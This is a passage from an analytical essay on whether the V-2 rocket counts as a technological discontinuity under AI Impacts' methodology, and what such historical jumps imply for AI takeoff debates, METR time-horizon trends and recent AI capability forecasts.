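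The size of Gagarin's jump also depends on where the trend starts. The last two records before his flight belonged to the X-15, a rocket plane that was improving faster than its predecessors. Extrapolating from the X-15 alone puts his flight only five years ahead of the trend. Heninger preferred the longer trend because the X-15 had set only two records, one of them two weeks before Gagarin's flight.

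However, Heninger did not count Apollo 8, which carried three people to the Moon in December 1968, as a robust discontinuity. Its jump is 19 years if the trend includes Gagarin's flight, and five years if the trend starts with the three records of 1964 to 1966. Heninger chose not to count it because he thought three records were enough for people to suspect an exponential trend.

### A possible reason for the V-2's verdict

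Heninger's reasoning about Apollo 8 suggests why Grace left the V-2 off her robust lists, although she gave no reason and decided two years before his study appeared. An observer in 1942 could reasonably have assumed a trend on which the V-2 was hardly early. Drawing an exponential instead of a line through AI Impacts' own end points reduces the jump from 120 years to 9.5.

The same switch cuts the Paris Gun's jump from 227 years of progress to 61, again on the study's own data. The gun stood out whichever trend shape Grace had in mind, but the V-2 might not have, which would explain why she called only the gun's jump robust. If the data had included the sounding balloons, the gun probably wouldn't have stood out either.

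## What the case can support in arguments about AI takeoff

AI Impacts collected past jumps so that people could argue about AI from a base rate, the frequency with which something has happened in similar cases. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Progress in AI resembles progress in other technologies.
2. Large jumps are uncommon in other technologies.
3. AI will therefore probably progress without a large jump, unless evidence specific to AI suggests otherwise.

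The V-2 is relevant only to the second premise. The exception in the conclusion allows for the view that AI progress will jump because AI systems may improve themselves. The history of rockets is little evidence against this view, since rockets don't design their successors.

### How common the jumps were

AI Impacts investigated 38 trends and found 88 jumps of ten years or more, 14 of them both large and robust. On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance per year of a large, robust jump. Such jumps accounted for an average of 14% of a trend's total progress.

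The second premise looks stronger on the annual rate of 0.1%, which implies about a 2% chance of a jump in the next twenty years, than on the 14% share of progress that came in jumps. But the share is more relevant to whether the last stretch to human-level AI will arrive in a jump. The totals helped persuade Grace that jumps were more common than she had thought, but both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the group went looking for jumps.

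The yearly rate also depends on how much early history one includes. When AI Impacts pools all the years of all its metrics, the rate for jumps of every kind falls to about 0.02%, largely because some trends include thousands of years of poor data.

The V-2 enters some of the project's totals and not others:

| Total | Number | 1942 flight | 1944 flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps of ten years or more | 88 | Counted | Counted |
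| Large jumps | 39 | Counted | Not counted |
| Robust jumps | 20 | Not counted | Not counted |
| Large and robust jumps | 14 | Not counted | Not counted |

If AI Impacts deleted both V-2 entries, neither the 0.1% nor the 14% would change. The Paris Gun matters more because it is the altitude record's only large, robust jump. If the missing balloon flights disqualify it, the share of trends with such a jump falls from 12 in 38 (32%) to 11 in 38 (29%).

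Two of the 38 trends concern AI itself, and neither had a jump of ten years. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a point four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out on the graph. AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and helped start the current AI boom, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. Grace thought two cases were too few to show whether AI trends resemble the others.

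### The V-2 as evidence for an abrupt takeoff

Someone who expects an abrupt takeoff can point out that the V-2 was a new kind of machine and overtook every gun, balloon and aircraft on its first successful flight. Other new kinds of machine did the same. Ships had held the speed record for crossing the Atlantic for centuries until 1919, when the first non-stop flight travelled at about four times the fastest liner's average speed.

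The altitude record also grew faster after the V-2. On an exponential trend, it doubled about every 34 years between 1783 and 1918, but by 1957 it was doubling about every four years. Grace found the same pattern in other trends. She judged at a glance that 15 of the trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and that in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the jump of 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. She suggested expecting more fast progress after a jump, but added that someone should check this before relying on it.

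This link is partly arithmetic. Suppose a record has been rising by 1 unit a year, the technology behind it starts to improve by 10 units a year, and nobody attempts a new record for twelve years. The next record is then 120 units higher. Under AI Impacts' formula, this is a jump of 108 years, although the technology never improved abruptly. A sharp rise in the growth rate tends to produce a jump if records are far enough apart.

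Grace's advice also requires forecasters to know how often a jump is followed by a change of pace, but her figures show only that most changes of pace come with a jump. Some jumps were not followed by faster progress. Shipbuilders took about forty years to exceed the *Great Eastern*, and nobody built anything taller than the Egyptian pyramids for nearly four thousand years. The V-2 is a good example of a jump followed by faster growth, but the project does not report how typical it was.

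### The V-2 as evidence for a smooth takeoff

The opposite reading is based on earlier rockets. If they were already improving quickly from a low base, as Robert Goddard's flights suggest, the V-2 was a surprise mainly to people tracking the overall altitude record.

Height was also a by-product of the range the German army wanted. AI Impacts sorted its metrics partly by how closely they matched the purpose of the work. It calls a metric a "feature" if it measures something good that falls well short of the whole purpose, such as the size of a ship. Product features made up 16 of the 38 trends but accounted for 73 of the 88 jumps. The six trends that roughly measured how well a product did its job had two jumps in total, neither of them large.

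Height fits the definition of a feature. On this evidence, the V-2 offers little support for claims about a metric that thousands of people are paid to improve, such as a leading AI company's score on a programming test. It may offer more support for claims about abilities that nobody is trying to improve. For example, a company that trains a model to write software may also make it good at breaking into software, possibly without anyone tracking that second ability.

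### A threshold that turned steady progress into a jump

The first intercontinental missile shows how a new technology can improve steadily and still break a record by a large margin. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* tracks how fast a weapon could cross the Atlantic. In 1945 an airliner, the Lockheed Constellation, held the record at 288 knots. The Soviet R-7 missile set the next record in 1957, at roughly 10,000 knots. That jump equaled about 500 years of progress at the previous rate, and Grace estimates that it cut the minimum time for a weapon to travel from Moscow to New York from around 14 hours to 24 minutes.

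Grace's explanation is that a missile coasts for most of its flight, so it cannot go far without going fast. For an object launched at 45 degrees over flat ground, without air resistance, the average speed across the ground is:

> crossing speed = √(gravity × range ÷ 2)

The shortest route across the Atlantic is about 2,800 km, and a missile needs a speed of about 3,700 metres per second (about 7,200 knots) to cover it. A slower missile would fall into the sea and set no record. The first rocket to cross therefore had to be about 25 times as fast as the Constellation, no matter how gradually rockets improved.

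The V-2 was an early point on that hidden trend. Its range of 320 km implies a crossing speed of about 2,400 knots, more than eight times the Constellation's. AI Impacts calculates that any missile crossing the Atlantic faster than 2,314 knots in 1957 would have counted as a jump of more than a century of progress. So the V-2 was already fast enough for a large jump during the war, but it didn't have the range to cross. Grace thinks an observer could have forecast the jump by noticing that rockets were improving faster than planes.

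An altitude record can be broken by any margin, whereas a transatlantic crossing has a minimum distance. A rocket that rose 43 km would have beaten the Paris Gun by less than a kilometre, and a missile with a range of only about 170 km would have reached that height. The army wanted nearly twice that range, and a missile that flies 320 km has to climb to about 80 km. The range requirement therefore worked somewhat like the width of the Atlantic, except that the army chose it. This makes the V-2's jump less useful for predicting AI, since much of its size came from one customer's choice of range.

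### Christiano, Yudkowsky and the use of the record

Paul Christiano, one of AI Impacts' founders, made the best-known case for a gradual takeoff in his February 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". He predicted that the world economy would finish doubling over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. His main reason was that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably have built a slightly worse one, which will already be changing the economy. The essay refers readers to AI Impacts' page on the same question but does not rely on the project's totals, which Grace published two years later.

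Christiano's prediction is also hard to test against an altitude record, because it concerns the output of the whole economy, which could grow smoothly even if many narrower metrics jumped.

In November 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published long exchanges between Christiano and its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought AI might go from modest economic effects to overwhelming ability with little in between. Much of their disagreement was about how to apply history. Yudkowsky objected that people can usually find a smooth curve after the event, but that doesn't mean they could have picked the right one beforehand. The V-2 illustrates his point fairly well, because few people in 1942 could have drawn the curve that makes it unsurprising.

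Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a forecast on which they differed and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano gave an AI about an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Yudkowsky had thought this about twice as likely as Christiano had, so the result favours his view, but it is weak evidence on a dispute this large. It shows only that progress was faster than Christiano expected, and fast progress need not involve a jump.

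People in this debate rarely mention the V-2, and their usual example of a jump is nuclear weapons. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate survey of fifty technologies, is an exception. It lists the V-2 as a plausible jump in rocketry and compares the cost of the German missile programme to that of the Manhattan Project.

People have made more use of Grace's observation about growth rates. After OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020, one participant in an online discussion of AI forecasts argued that GPT-3 and the Go program AlphaGo were discontinuities because both had arrived earlier than people expected, and that more fast progress was likely. But arriving earlier than expected does not make something a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense. By 2025 and 2026, people arguing about jumps in AI were mostly measuring AI directly.

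### Whether calendar years hide jumps in AI

A reader commenting on Grace's 2020 results objected to measuring jumps in calendar years. The reader argued that in a field that already moves fast, a new record has to be enormous to be ten years ahead of the trend, so the method rules out most recent technologies. The reader proposed measuring against the general pace of technological progress instead, and suspected that AlexNet would then count as a discontinuity.

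Recent measurements of AI bear this out. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their "time horizon", the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. On that trend, a jump of ten years would be:

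> 120 months ÷ 3.6 months ≈ 33 doublings ≈ a factor of 10 billion

The best public models had reached tasks of up to 27 hours. A jump of ten years' progress would take them to tasks that would take one person, working nonstop, about 33 million years. No AI model will ever be a moderate discontinuity on this metric, even if it has large effects on the world.

The conclusion holds even though the exact factor is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Changing the doubling time by 10% in either direction still gives a factor of between one billion and 140 billion.

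A better reason for caution about the factor is that equal multiples of time are not equally hard for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs from 228 tasks and found that difficulty barely rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A model that made the first increase would seem to leap ahead without having improved much.

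Even a result that would have startled specialists falls far short of the ten-year threshold. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had thought there were reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. Reaching that from about one hour in March would have taken three doublings in five months. At the historical pace of 210 days per doubling, that would have put progress about 16 months ahead of the trend. Greenblatt found that progress was actually somewhat faster than before, without any very large jumps.

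The V-2 doubled the altitude record in 1942, from 42.3 km to 85 km. That put it 120 years ahead of AI Impacts' linear trend. The same proportional gain in AI, a model that doubled the record time horizon overnight, would be 3.6 months ahead of trend.

### Seven months ahead of trend

The clearest recent candidate for a jump in AI is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026 because of its skill at hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen tests of cybersecurity skill, most of which measure whether a model can exploit a known software flaw. Mythos Preview came out about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

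Seven months is about 6% of the smallest jump that AI Impacts counts, but it is nearly half the length of the trend Epoch AI measured it against, so it does not look small on the graph.

As with the cotton gin and the atomic bomb, the result depends on the metric. Epoch AI could not tell how much Mythos Preview had improved at finding software flaws, as opposed to exploiting them. In May, reports of serious flaws at 21 organisations were 262% above their 2025 level, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits to the search for flaws. In curl, which is heavily checked software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

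Some commentators explain Mythos the way Grace explains the missile. *5 Takes on Mythos* describes "a dangerous threshold effect", and *Claude Mythos #3* argues that the model was on trend, given its size and the time that had passed, but crossed a line beyond which its hacking skills became frightening. This is plausible, though nobody has identified a threshold for hacking as definite as the distance a missile must travel to cross an ocean.

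Progress may also have sped up around the same time, as it did after the V-2. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate closely.

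dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that it also fits a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep. That would be Grace's pattern of a jump and a new growth rate together. The speed-up may be narrower than such graphs suggest, however. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds acceleration on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and developers have aimed their training.

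### What years are good for

The best argument for expressing a jump in calendar years is that this measures how much warning people lose. AI Impacts notes that if advanced AI came with a large jump, it would arguably be more likely to arrive sooner than predicted and take people by surprise. Legislators and safety researchers do not work faster when AI progress speeds up, so if a model arrives seven months early, they lose seven months of warning, however much the technology improves in that time.

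This defends the unit but not the ten-year threshold. How much a lost month matters depends on how many months there were to begin with. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would take nine and a half months to go from 27-hour tasks to tasks of a working month, about 167 hours. A seven-month jump would cut that to two and a half months. In 1942 it would hardly have mattered if an altitude record came seven months early, because the trend had taken 134 years to rise by 40 km.

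How much warning a jump takes away also depends on who is watching. A commenter on *A prior for technological discontinuities* asked whether progress in large ships was continuous from the point of view of the Aztecs. By October 1942, the engineers at Peenemünde had been running test flights for years, while almost everyone else had only the public record, in which nothing had risen higher than a shell from the Paris Gun.
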